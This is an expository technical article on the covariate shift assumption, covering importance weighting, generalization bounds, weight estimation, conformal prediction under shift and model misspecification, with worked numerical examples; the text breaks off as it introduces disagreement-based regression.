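# The covariate shift assumption in machine learning and how it fails when the deployment environment changes

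## What the covariate shift assumption says

The covariate shift assumption is a premise in statistics and machine learning about how the data used to train a predictive model relate to the data the model is later used on. Under the assumption, the mix of inputs may differ between the two, but the probability of each outcome for a given input stays the same. A hospital relies on this assumption if it trains a risk model on its own patients, installs it in a town with older residents, and expects predictions for a 70-year-old to be as good there as at home. Labelled data are expensive and nearly always come from the past or from somewhere else, so people who deploy models make this assumption constantly, often without stating it.

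### Risk, and what a test set measures

Supervised learning starts from pairs (x, y). The covariates x are the inputs that the model sees, such as the pixels of an image or a patient's age and blood pressure, and y is the outcome to predict. A learning algorithm picks a predictor h from a hypothesis class, the set of predictors open to it. A loss function ℓ puts a number on each mistake; in classification the usual choice is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of h is its expected loss over a distribution p of pairs:

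$$R_p(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\,[\ell(y, h(x))]$$

With the 0/1 loss, risk is the error rate. Practitioners do not know p, so they cannot compute the risk directly. They instead average the loss over a sample, which gives the empirical risk.

What connects the average to the expectation is the i.i.d. assumption (independent and identically distributed): each pair is a separate draw from the same p. Lemberger and Panico (2020), in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*, give the typical form of the guarantee. For every h in the class at once, with probability at least 1 − δ,

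$$R_p(h) \le \hat R(h) + \text{const}\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

where R̂(h) is the empirical risk, m is the number of examples and d measures how rich the hypothesis class is. More data shrink the last term and a richer class enlarges it. But p is the same on both sides: examples from p bound the risk under p.

The same goes for held-out accuracy, the score on examples that the algorithm did not train on. Suppose a classifier gets 95% of 10,000 held-out examples right. The standard error is about 0.2 percentage points, so 95% is a precise estimate of accuracy on the distribution that supplied those examples. Accuracy in deployment could still be 60%, and testing on another million examples from the same source would only narrow the interval around 95%.

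*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), gives the extreme case. A model separates cats from dogs, and then every label flips while the pictures stay the same. A classifier that was right 95% of the time is now right 5% of the time, and nobody can detect the change from the pictures alone. A test result therefore carries over to a new environment only under some assumption about how the two distributions relate.

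### Splitting the joint distribution

Any joint distribution of inputs and outcomes factors into two pieces:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$$

P(X) is how often each input turns up. P(Y|X), the conditional, is the probability of each outcome given the input. Write "tr" for the training distribution and "dep" for the deployment distribution. Covariate shift is then the case in which

$$P_{tr}(X) \neq P_{dep}(X), \qquad P_{tr}(Y\mid X) = P_{dep}(Y\mid X)$$

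To see what the equality buys, take a fixed predictor h and let r(x) be its expected loss on inputs equal to x. This number depends on h and on the conditional and on nothing else, so under covariate shift it is the same in both places. The two risks are

$$R_{tr}(h) = \int p_{tr}(x)\,r(x)\,dx, \qquad R_{dep}(h) = \int p_{dep}(x)\,r(x)\,dx$$

Under covariate shift, a model's training and deployment risks are averages of the same function r(x) (the expected loss at input x) over different input distributions. Labelled training data provide information about r(x), and importance weights (each input's density in deployment divided by its density in training) adjust the average to match the deployment distribution.

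Accuracy can still change under covariate shift. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with a single covariate. The training inputs form two normal clusters centred at −2 and 2, each with variance 0.5, and the probability that y = 1 rises steeply around x = 0, following 1/(1 + exp(−x/0.2)). In deployment, the cluster centres move to −1 and 1 but the probability curve stays the same, so more inputs fall near zero, where the label is less certain. Assuming equal-sized clusters, these figures imply that the best possible classifier, which predicts 1 whenever x is positive, errs on about 0.5% of training inputs and about 6% of deployment inputs. The same classifier is optimal in both settings, but a held-out test on the training distribution would understate its deployment error rate roughly twelvefold.

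The assumption is most plausible when the inputs cause the outcome. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Amos Storkey gives the example of using people's recent smoking habits to predict whether they will develop lung cancer within five years. A public smoking ban then changes those habits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 3% for smokers and 0.5% for everyone else, and that the share of smokers falls from 40% to 20%. The overall cancer rate drops from 1.5% to 1.0% even though the risk for each group stays the same, so P(Y) can change under covariate shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this "mixed" covariate shift and reserves "pure" covariate shift for cases where P(Y) stays the same.

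The assumption can fail even in this example. Storkey sets passive smoking aside in a footnote, but a ban that reduces smoke in bars also lowers the risk for non-smokers, so the conditional distribution changes along with the input distribution. Whether the assumption holds also depends on the choice of covariates. Suppose the risk at any given number of cigarettes a day stays the same, but the model's only input is whether a person smokes. If heavy smokers cut down, the average risk among smokers falls, so the assumption is false for smoking status even though it is true for cigarettes a day. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) accordingly defines dataset shift relative to an explicit set of covariates, and examines whether the covariate shift property still holds when that set carries less information.

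### Origin, and the tie to selection bias

Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). He had in mind sample surveys and designed experiments, where the observed covariates follow a different distribution from those in the whole population. In the volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Shimodaira recalls that he coined the term for his title to indicate the context. Years later, after a talk in Tokyo, Shun-ichi Amari asked him why he had chosen that name, and he took the question as a sign that the attempt had failed. He adds that statisticians had long known the underlying problem as selection bias, of which covariate shift is "only a special form".

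The connection is short enough to write out. Let s = 1 mark the members of the population who end up in the training data. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(y\mid x, s=1) = \frac{P(s=1\mid x,y)\,P(y\mid x)}{P(s=1\mid x)}$$

If selection depends on x alone, then P(s=1|x,y) equals P(s=1|x), the two terms cancel, and the selected sample has the same distribution of y given x as the population. Such selection therefore causes at most covariate shift.

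The assumption can easily fail in credit scoring, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues discuss. A lender learns who defaults only among the applicants it approved. If it approved them on the basis of the application form alone, and the model uses the whole form, the assumption holds. But if a loan officer also turned away people who seemed evasive in the interview, and evasive people default more often, then approved applicants default less often than rejected ones with identical forms. A model trained on the approved applicants therefore underestimates the probability of default given the form for the whole applicant population.

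Covariate shift is also broader than selection on x, because it allows the training data to include inputs that never occur in deployment. Under selection on x, the training data is a sample from the deployment population, so it can contain only inputs that occur in that population.

### Label shift and conditional shift

Other assumptions hold a different part of the joint distribution fixed. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes each type of shift by the factor that changes. Covariate shift changes P(X) and keeps P(Y|X). Label shift, often called prior shift or prior probability shift, changes P(Y) and keeps P(X|Y). Conditional shift, also known as concept shift or concept drift, changes P(Y|X).

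Label shift suits problems in which the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Suppose 90% of people with flu cough and 10% of people without it do. When 10% of patients have flu, 18 in every 100 cough, and 9 of those 18 have flu, so P(Y|X), the chance of flu given a cough, is 0.5. If an epidemic raises the share with flu to 50%, 50 in every 100 cough, and 45 of those 50 have flu. P(Y|X) has risen to 0.9, even though the rates of coughing among people with and without flu haven't changed. A model trained under the covariate shift assumption would keep the old P(Y|X) and badly underestimate flu among people who cough. P(X) has changed too, so someone who watched only the inputs would see more coughing patients but couldn't tell whether covariate shift or label shift was the cause.

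In a borderline case, both assumptions hold. If everyone with flu coughed and no one else did, a cough would mean flu with certainty, whatever the prevalence, and the epidemic would not change P(Y|X). The same is true whenever the label is a deterministic function of the input, because P(Y|X) is then always 0 or 1 and shifting the class proportions cannot change it. *Environment and Distribution Shift* makes this point and adds that methods built on label shift are often more convenient here, because labels are much simpler than images. Deterministic labels do not guarantee label shift, however. If a classifier of cats and dogs is trained on photographs and then used on cartoons, each picture may still have one right answer, but what a typical cat looks like has changed, so P(X|Y) has changed and label shift fails.

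The same chapter illustrates conditional shift with the names of soft drinks, which vary across the United States. A model that learned in one region which word goes with a picture of a fizzy drink will be wrong in another, even though the picture is the same. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve "concept shift" for cases where the distribution of the inputs stays the same (or the distribution of the outcomes, where the outcome causes the inputs), but P(X) and P(Y|X) can change together. They call that combination rarer and currently impossible to solve. The smoking ban gives reason to doubt that it is rarer. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* makes the more careful claim that no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relationship between inputs and labels, and that a remedy therefore needs new information, possibly new labelled examples.

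### A looser use of the term

Many people use "covariate shift" for any change in the inputs, or for any change at all. A practitioner's tutorial entitled *covariate shift* (2021) defines it as changes in the distribution of features between training and test data, without requiring P(Y|X) to stay fixed. Specialists also use the term broadly. The abstract of *Mixture Regression for Covariate Shift*, by Storkey and Sugiyama, applies it to all situations where training and test data come from different distributions. One of the definitions that Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected even applies it when P(Y|X) differs between two times, which is the opposite of the usual meaning. Some of the confusion may come from Shimodaira's original paper, because the sentence they quote from it mentions only the two densities of x. His method implicitly assumes that P(Y|X) stays fixed, since a ratio of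 input densities can correct only for a change in the inputs.

*Environment and Distribution Shift* uses the term loosely when it describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The startup had samples from sick patients but found healthy men of that age hard to recruit, so it took blood from university students as the healthy controls. The chapter calls the result "extreme covariate shift", but its own definition requires the probability of the label given the input to stay the same. Here that probability changed, which is a worse problem. The startup chose its subjects by their label, so practically every older man in its data was sick, while many of the older men who would take the test are healthy. Reweighting the inputs would not have corrected this difference.

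Training losses can be reweighted to estimate the deployment risk because the assumption holds the conditional distribution of y given x equal in training and deployment. If the conditionals differ, the expected loss r(x) may change at every x, and no weighted average of the training losses can be relied on to give the deployment risk. An alarm that detects a change in the inputs shows that the distribution of x has changed, but not that the conditional distribution has stayed the same.

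### The premises of a guarantee

The equality does not suffice by itself either. Shai Ben-David, in the closing comments of the collection by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, calls the assumption "practically vacuous" unless one also restricts the possible labelling functions. In a large input space the same point hardly ever appears in both samples, so any pattern of labels is consistent with a shared conditional. All the training labels could be 1 and all the deployment labels 0, under one fixed labelling function, if the two distributions sit on different parts of the space. To get from labelled training data to a claim about deployment risk, one needs the following premises:

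- P(Y|X) is the same in training and deployment, for the covariates that the model actually sees.
- The inputs overlap: whatever can occur in deployment also occurs in training, with a density ratio that is not too large. Where the training density is zero, the training conditional is not even defined. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats this as a defect in existing measures of conditional shift, and proposes one that pairs training inputs with deployment inputs and so keeps a unique value when the two ranges differ.
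- Either the importance weights can be estimated well enough from data, or the hypothesis class is well-specified, meaning that it contains the true relationship between X and Y. In the second case, as Shimodaira showed, ordinary unweighted maximum likelihood is already the best choice in large samples.
- The deployment inputs have a distribution that does not depend on the model. *Environment and Distribution Shift* imagines a lender whose model finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay and applicants in sneakers default. Once the lender starts deciding loans on that basis, everybody turns up in Oxfords, and the shoes no longer predict repayment.

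## How reweighting training data yields a guarantee

If the distribution of labels given inputs is the same in training and deployment, the training distribution covers the deployment inputs, and the exact importance weights are known, then a four-line derivation shows that labelled training data determine the deployment risk of any predictor.

### The reweighting identity

$$
\begin{aligned}
R_{dep}(h) &= \iint \ell(y,h(x))\;p_{dep}(y\mid x)\,p_{dep}(x)\,dy\,dx && (1)\\
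&= \iint \ell(y,h(x))\;p_{tr}(y\mid x)\,p_{dep}(x)\,dy\,dx && (2)\\
&= \iint \ell(y,h(x))\;p_{tr}(y\mid x)\,\frac{p_{dep}(x)}{p_{tr}(x)}\,p_{tr}(x)\,dy\,dx && (3)\\
&= \mathbb{E}_{tr}\,[\,w(x)\,\ell(y,h(x))\,] && (4)
\end{aligned}
$$

Line (2) replaces the deployment conditional with the training conditional, which the stable conditional assumption allows. Line (3) multiplies and divides by the training density. This step requires overlap, meaning that the training density is positive wherever the deployment density is. Line (4) writes the ratio of deployment density to training density as w(x), leaving an average over the training distribution.

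Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, reach the same result from a different starting point. They start with the ratio of the two joint densities and cancel the conditional. Each example's weight then depends only on x, so unlabelled inputs are enough to compute it. If the conditional did not cancel, the weight would also depend on the label, and computing it would require labelled data from deployment.

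Even if the distribution of labels given inputs stays the same, the weighted average omits the losses on deployment inputs that never occur in training. Because losses are not negative, the estimate of deployment loss is too low.

In the earlier example, a hospital installs its risk model in a town with older residents. Suppose the model makes more mistakes on old patients than on young ones. The numbers in this example are invented.

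| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training patients | 90% | 10% |
| Share of deployment patients | 30% | 70% |
| Error rate, same in both places | 5% | 30% |
| Importance weight | 1/3 | 7 |

The training error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%. The deployment error is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 30% = 22.5%, three times as high. Weighting the hospital's own records also gives 22.5% (0.9 × 1/3 × 5% + 0.1 × 7 × 30%), without requiring the outcomes of any patients in the town.

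### What the weights cost

The weights average 1 over the training distribution, here 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 7. Their spread is what makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 labelled patients, about 100 are old, and those 100 carry 70% of the total weight. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give the usual rule of thumb for the effective sample size:

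$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}$$

In large samples, the effective sample size is close to the number of examples divided by the mean squared weight. For the hospital, the mean squared weight is 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 49 = 5, so 1,000 patients give an effective sample size of about 200.

The formula uses only the weights and does not account for where the mistakes fall, which in this hospital is mostly in the heavily weighted group. The standard error of the weighted estimate is about 3.8 percentage points, roughly what 120 labelled patients from the town would give. Dividing the weights by their sum, as many practitioners do, raises that equivalent sample size to about 160. The formula's figure of 200 is therefore right only in order of magnitude.

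### Bounds for a finite sample

With m labelled examples one computes the weighted empirical risk,

$$\hat R_w(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m w(x_i)\,\ell(y_i,h(x_i)),$$

and the open question is how far it can stray from the deployment risk. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, answer it for losses between 0 and 1, known weights, and a labelling function that is the same in both places. If no weight exceeds M, then for a predictor h chosen before seeing the sample, with probability at least 1 − δ,

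$$R_{dep}(h) \le \hat R_w(h) + \frac{2M\log(1/\delta)}{3m} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,d_2\log(1/\delta)}{m}}, \qquad d_2 = \mathbb{E}_{tr}[w(x)^2]$$

The largest weight M limits how much one example can move the average. Its term shrinks like 1/m, so the last term usually dominates. That term contains d₂, the mean squared weight, where an unweighted bound would have a 1, so m/d₂ replaces m as the sample size, as in the rule of thumb. (Cortes and colleagues write d₂ as the exponential of a Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are.) The factor log(1/δ) grows as the required confidence rises. If the algorithm uses the data to pick h from a finite hypothesis class H, log(1/δ) becomes log|H| + log(1/δ), because the bound must then hold for every hypothesis in H at once.

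For the hospital, with M = 7, d₂ = 5, m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the two extra terms are 1.4 and 17.3 percentage points. An estimate of 22.5% therefore guarantees a deployment error below about 41%. Without any shift, the extra terms would total about 8 points. With the shift, if the algorithm had chosen the model from a million candidates, they would total 49 points, and the bound would be too loose to be of much use.

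A better proof could not remove the dependence on d₂. Cortes and colleagues prove that, for any class containing a predictor that is always wrong, there is at least some fixed positive probability that the weighted and true risks of some predictor in the class differ by √((d₂ − 1)/4m) or more. This gap arises because the always-wrong predictor has a true risk of 1, while its weighted empirical risk is the average of the sampled weights, which has variance (d₂ − 1)/m.

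A largest weight often does not exist. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) takes two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and 0.05. By any reasonable standard they are nearly the same, yet their ratio grows without limit far out in the tail, and M is infinite. The mean squared weight is e^(0.05²), or about 1.0025, so the shift costs almost nothing. For the case where d₂ is finite and M may not be, Cortes and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every h in the class at once,

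$$R_{dep}(h) \le \hat R_w(h) + 2^{5/4}\sqrt{d_2}\left(\frac{p\log(2me/p)+\log(4/\delta)}{m}\right)^{3/8}$$

Here p is the pseudo-dimension, which measures how rich an infinite class is and replaces log|H|, while M no longer appears. The exponent has dropped from 1/2 to 3/8, so halving the extra term takes more than six times the data instead of four. Part of that loss comes from simplifying the bound. As *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* explains, the 3/8 results from replacing an awkward expression with a simpler and slightly larger one, and Cortes and colleagues mention a sharper version with a faster rate. *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (2013) later gave detailed proofs, and *Relative Deviation Margin Bounds* (2020) improved on them.

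The constants make the bound too loose to certify a model in most applications. With d₂ = 5 and p = 10, the extra term is still about 19 percentage points after a million examples. The bound is useful because it shows that success depends on d₂. For two normal distributions, d₂ is finite only if the training standard deviation exceeds about 0.71 times the deployment one. Cortes and colleagues tested ratios on either side of this threshold by training a linear classifier with exact importance weights on mixtures of normal distributions. With a ratio of 0.75, the error fell fairly quickly. With a ratio of 0.3, it was still close to chance (50%) after 5,000 examples, because the choice of classifier depended on a few points far from the centre that had received enormous weights. Small shifts in each of many covariates can have the same effect, because the mean squared weight multiplies across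 independent covariates.

Capping the weights is an obvious remedy, but it introduces an error that does not shrink with more data. If the hospital caps its weights at 3, the mean squared weight falls from 5 to 1, and its estimate of the deployment error falls from 22.5% to 10.5%. When Cortes and colleagues capped the largest 1% of weights in their experiment, performance got worse. It improved when they sorted the weights into bands and gave every example the average weight of its band, using cross-validation to choose the bands. These experiments concern small hypothesis classes. In large neural networks, weighting the loss can have little effect on the trained predictor.

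### Estimating the weights from unlabelled inputs

In practice, the weights have to be estimated, usually with unlabelled inputs from deployment. Most methods estimate the ratio of the two input densities directly, because when the densities are estimated separately and then divided, small errors in the denominator become large errors in the ratio.

The simplest trains a classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart. Label every training input 0 and every deployment input 1, pool them, and fit any classifier that outputs a probability p̂(x) that x came from deployment. The weight is then

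$$\hat w(x) = \frac{n_{tr}}{n_{dep}}\cdot\frac{\hat p(x)}{1-\hat p(x)}$$

where the first factor corrects for the sizes of the two samples. Pool 1,000 patients from the hospital with 1,000 from the town, and there are 800 old patients, 700 of them from the town. The classifier should give an old patient a probability of 7/8, and the odds are 7, which is the right weight. For the young the odds are 300 to 900, or 1/3.

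Kernel mean matching finds one weight per training example without using a classifier. It chooses the weights so that the weighted training inputs have the same average features as the deployment inputs. With age as the only feature, this means matching the mean age. A kernel function implicitly supplies a very large set of features, so matching all their averages amounts to matching the distributions. Kouw and Loog write this as a quadratic optimisation problem in which no weight is negative and the weights average about 1.

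Other methods fit a formula for the whole weight function, usually a weighted sum of simple bump-shaped functions. The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) makes the reweighted training density as close as possible to the deployment density in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Most of that divergence does not depend on the weights. What is left is an instruction that needs no density at all: maximise the average of log ŵ(x) over the deployment inputs, while keeping the average of ŵ(x) over the training inputs at 1. Least-squares importance fitting minimises the squared error between ŵ and the true ratio. The true ratio is unknown, but expanding the square leaves

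$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{tr}[\hat w(x)^2] - \mathbb{E}_{dep}[\hat w(x)] + \text{const},$$

and a sample average can stand in for each expectation. The unconstrained version, uLSIF, drops the requirement that weights be non-negative, so that the fit reduces to solving a system of linear equations.

With two age groups, all these methods give 1/3 and 7, up to sampling error. Their results differ when x is continuous or has many components, because almost no two inputs are then the same and each method has to smooth in its own way.

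Whatever the method, the estimated weights put an error into the result that the bounds above do not cover. It equals

$$R_{dep}(h) - \mathbb{E}_{tr}[\hat w(x)\,\ell(y,h(x))] = \mathbb{E}_{tr}[(w(x)-\hat w(x))\,\ell(y,h(x))]$$

If ŵ averages 1, as w does, and the loss lies between 0 and 1, this is at most half the mean absolute error of the weights. Suppose the hospital believes that half the town's patients are old, when the true share is 70%. Its weights are 5/9 and 5, with a mean absolute error of 0.4, so the risk estimate could be off by up to 20 percentage points. The estimate is actually 17.5%, which is off by 5 points, because the two groups' error rates differ by only 25 points. Errors in the weights bias the risk estimate to the extent that they correlate with the loss. Collecting more unlabelled inputs reduces the errors in the weights, provided that the formula for the weights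 can represent the true ratio, but collecting more outcome labels does not.

### Prediction sets with a coverage guarantee

Importance weights also support a guarantee about individual predictions. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s on, turns any predictor into one that outputs a range and promises that the range contains the true outcome with a chosen probability, say 90%. The original promise requires training and deployment data to come from the same distribution. Tibshirani and colleagues extended it to covariate shift. The common version, for a numerical outcome and a target coverage of 1 − α, runs as follows:

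1. Fit a predictor μ on one part of the labelled data.
2. On the other n labelled examples, the calibration set, compute the score Sᵢ = |yᵢ − μ(xᵢ)|, the size of each miss.
3. For a new input x, give each calibration score a share proportional to its importance weight, w(xᵢ). Add one fictitious score of infinity, in place of the new case's unknown score, with a share proportional to w(x). Scale the shares so that they add up to 1.
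4. Let q be the smallest number such that the scores up to q hold a total share of at least 1 − α. The output is the interval from μ(x) − q to μ(x) + q.

Under the covariate shift assumption and overlap, with the true weights, the interval C(X) satisfies

$$P\,(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1-\alpha$$

for a new pair (X, Y) from the deployment distribution. The weights need to be right only up to a constant factor, which cancels in step 3. The statement holds for every n and for any predictor, so the hypothesis class does not have to contain the true relationship. A poor predictor simply gets wide intervals.

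The proof treats the n calibration pairs and the new pair as one unordered collection and uses the probability that each pair is the one from deployment. Because P(Y|X) is the same in training and deployment, the outcomes add no information about which pair that is beyond what the inputs give, so each pair's probability is proportional to its weight. These probabilities are the shares in step 3. If P(Y|X) differs, the outcomes do add information, and the shares are wrong.

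Suppose the hospital predicts length of stay to within two days for 95% of young patients and 60% of old ones. This amounts to 91.5% of its own patients, so an unweighted 90% interval would be about two days either way or slightly narrower. In the town, only 70.5% of patients would fall within two days of the prediction. The weighted method estimates this lower figure from the calibration data and widens the interval. If there are very few calibration data, the interval can be infinite. With nine young patients and one old one, for example, the fictitious score would hold 7/17 of the total weight for a new old patient, which is more than the 10% that a 90% interval can leave out.

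Tibshirani and colleagues tried the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from NASA aerofoils, with five covariates. They resampled the test points to create a shift and repeated the experiment on 5,000 random splits. Unweighted 90% intervals covered 82.2% of outcomes on average. Using the true weights raised coverage to 90.8%, and using weights estimated by a classifier raised it to 91.0%, whether the classifier was logistic regression or a random forest. Coverage varied more from split to split than it did without a shift, by about the amount expected from the smaller effective sample size. The test favoured the method, because resampling on the inputs makes the covariate shift assumption true by construction, and the log of the true weight was linear in the covariates, as logistic regression assumes. Even so, the random forests sometimes estimated a probability of exactly 1 that a point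 came from deployment, which gives an infinite weight, so the researchers clipped the probabilities at 0.01 and 0.99.

The 90% is an average over patients and over the calibration sets that the hospital might have drawn. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) notes that restoring the average by weighting does not ensure good coverage at each input. In the town, 97% coverage of the young and 87% of the old would still average 90%. The hospital also has only one calibration set. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, points out that, even without a shift, the deployed prediction set covers less than the target for about half of possible calibration samples. He bounds the shortfall for most samples, so a user can raise the target level in advance to compensate.

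How much calibration data this takes depends on the weights. In Pournaderi's main example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the training data and 1% of the deployment population, and its weight is about 21. Earlier bounds scaled with the largest weight, as though the calibration set were 21 times smaller. For 95% coverage, the leading term of his bound depends mainly on the average weight among the 5% of the deployment population with the highest weights. That average is 5.2, so the penalty is about a quarter as large. Another paper, *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026), shows that, under mild conditions on the scores, the error in coverage shrinks like 1/√n if and only if the mean squared weight is finite, regardless of the largest weight. The mean squared weight is the same quantity as d₂, derived here in a different way.

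### Coverage when the weights are estimated

The exact guarantee assumes the weights are correct. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) states that the covariate shift assumption must hold and that the user must know the ratio or approximate it well. According to Pournaderi, Lei and Candès showed that with estimated weights, average coverage falls by at most half the mean absolute error of the weights. For the hospital that took the town to be 50% old, this bound guarantees at least 70% coverage from a nominal 90% interval. The bound is cautious, since with only two groups and a large calibration set, coverage could not fall below 86%. But the hospital does not know the error of its weights, so it cannot calculate either figure.

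One response is to raise the target coverage to compensate for the error. The method in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) learns capped weights. True weights average 1, so the amount by which the capped weights' average falls below 1 measures how much weight the cap removed, and unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate it. If the hospital caps its weights at 6.5, they average 0.95, and it must aim for 95% coverage to be sure of 90%, plus an allowance for sampling error. A cap of 3 would remove 0.4, which would push the target above 100%. The method cannot estimate the error that arises if its family of weight functions does not contain the true ratio.

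Estimated weights can also do better than true ones. Suppose 120 of the 1,000 calibration patients are old, when 100 were expected. The true weights then give old patients 74% of the total weight, when the right figure is 70%. Weights estimated from the same 1,000 patients adjust for the extra 20 and give 70%. For weights that follow a parametric formula, Pournaderi proves that the variance of the coverage can be lower with estimated weights than with true ones. He also shows that a bootstrap, which measures variability by resampling the data, gets the variance right only if it re-estimates the weights for each resample. A wrong formula still causes bias. Doubly robust methods address that bias by adding a model of how the scores depend on the inputs, so that accuracy in one of the two models can make up for errors in the other. Their guarantees hold only in the limit of large samples.

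Choosing the weight estimator with the smallest error is not a safe rule. *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) reverses the usual procedure by fixing the size of the prediction set and reporting the probability of a miss. In most cases, the reported probability depends on the weights only through the share that falls on the calibration points the sets missed, so a classifier whose weights have a lower mean squared error can produce a worse report. The paper lists as a limitation that there is still no check for when estimated weights can be trusted.

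## When the model class cannot represent the true relationship

Importance weights reduce the effective sample size and are hard to estimate. Shimodaira showed in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* that they are unnecessary in large samples if the model class contains the true relationship. Unweighted maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed outcomes most probable, then converges to that relationship. If the class is misspecified, unweighted fitting converges to the predictor that fits best on the training inputs, which may fit badly on the deployment inputs. Importance weights are then the best choice in large samples.

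### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose that y = x² exactly, that x takes only the values 0, 1 and 2, and that the hypothesis class contains only straight lines.

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True y | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Training frequency | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Deployment frequency | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Importance weight | 0.22 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Best line for training, −0.21 + 1.63x | −0.21 | 1.42 | 3.05 |
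| Best line for deployment, −0.95 + 2.37x | −0.95 | 1.42 | 3.79 |

The least-squares line for the training frequencies is off by 0.95 at x = 2. Because x = 2 is rare in training, the line's mean squared error in training is only 0.19. In deployment, its error is 0.10 × 0.21² + 0.45 × 0.42² + 0.45 × 0.95², or about 0.49. The best line for deployment has an error of 0.19 there, and least squares with the weights in the table produces that line from training data. Without the weights, the deployment error stays at about 0.49 no matter how much training data is used.

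Held-out data from the training distribution would also favor the wrong line, because that line has the lower error there. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that ordinary cross-validation is biased under covariate shift. Importance weights can correct this too.

A quadratic model, a + bx + cx², needs no weights. It passes through all three points, so its error is zero at each of them and it remains the best fit when their frequencies change.

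Shimodaira found that with moderate sample sizes it is best to weight the data only partially, by raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1. In the straight-line example, a power of ½ gives a deployment error of 0.25 and an effective sample size that is 76% of the actual one, compared with 40% under full weights. Shimodaira also proposed an information criterion for choosing how strongly to weight. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) compares that criterion with cross-validation and its own model-averaging method. The model-averaging method stayed competitive in simulations where a linear model had to fit cubic terms and interactions.

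### What weights cost a correct model

Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short argument for why a correct model needs no weights. Let θ* be the true parameter, let the loss be the negative log-likelihood, and let q be any distribution of inputs. Then

$$R_q(\theta)-R_q(\theta^*)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]\ge 0$$

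The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, so θ* is at least as good as any other parameter at every x, and therefore under every mix of inputs, including those in training and deployment. Weights change only how noisy the estimate is.

Weighting usually adds error when the model class can represent the true relationship. Suppose the frequencies are those in the table, but the truth is a straight line plus noise of variance σ². With n training examples, the expected squared error in deployment, beyond the noise, is about 3.1σ²/n for the unweighted fit and 4.7σ²/n for the weighted one. The weighted fit therefore needs about 50% more examples to reach the same error.

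Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that this advantage is general. For a broad set of well-specified parametric models, the excess deployment loss of unweighted maximum likelihood is of the order

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(I_{dep}\,I_{tr}^{-1})}{n}$$

The two matrices are the Fisher information under the training and deployment input distributions. The inverse of the training matrix describes how uncertain the parameters remain after training, and the deployment matrix describes how much that uncertainty matters in deployment. Given enough data, no other method does better by more than a constant factor.

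Their theorem does not require the importance weights to be bounded. Suppose a linear regression has d standard normal covariates, and deployment triples the standard deviation of each. The mean squared weight is then infinite, and the bounds for weighted learning fail. Yet the trace is only 9d, so a correct linear model needs about nine times as many examples as it would without the shift. But Ge and colleagues also give examples with a misspecified model in which the unweighted estimate converges to the wrong answer and the weighted estimate to the right one, though their guarantee for the weighted estimate does require bounded weights.

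### How a small misfit grows

Few model classes contain the true regression function. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) work out how much error a slightly wrong class can cause. They assume that some predictor in the class is within ε of the true function at every input, so its squared error is at most ε² under any input distribution. Even with unlimited training data, unweighted least squares can have a deployment error of nearly Cε², where C is the largest importance weight. They call this misspecification amplification.

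The proof uses only two predictors. With ε = 0.1 and C = 25, the first predictor, f̄, is off by 0.1 everywhere, so its squared error is 0.01. The second is exactly right on 96% of training inputs and off by 0.5 on the other 4%, so its training error is 0.04 × 0.25, also 0.01. If the second has even slightly lower training error, least squares selects it. If all deployment inputs then fall in the 4%, its squared error is 0.25.

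The effect was milder with the curve. The line 2x − 0.5 is off by exactly 0.5 at each of the three points, so its squared error is 0.25 under any mix of those inputs. Least squares gave a different line, with slightly lower training error but nearly twice the deployment error.

Weights would repair both cases, but they require some knowledge of the deployment distribution. Amortila and colleagues propose an algorithm for when there is none, called disagreement-based regression:

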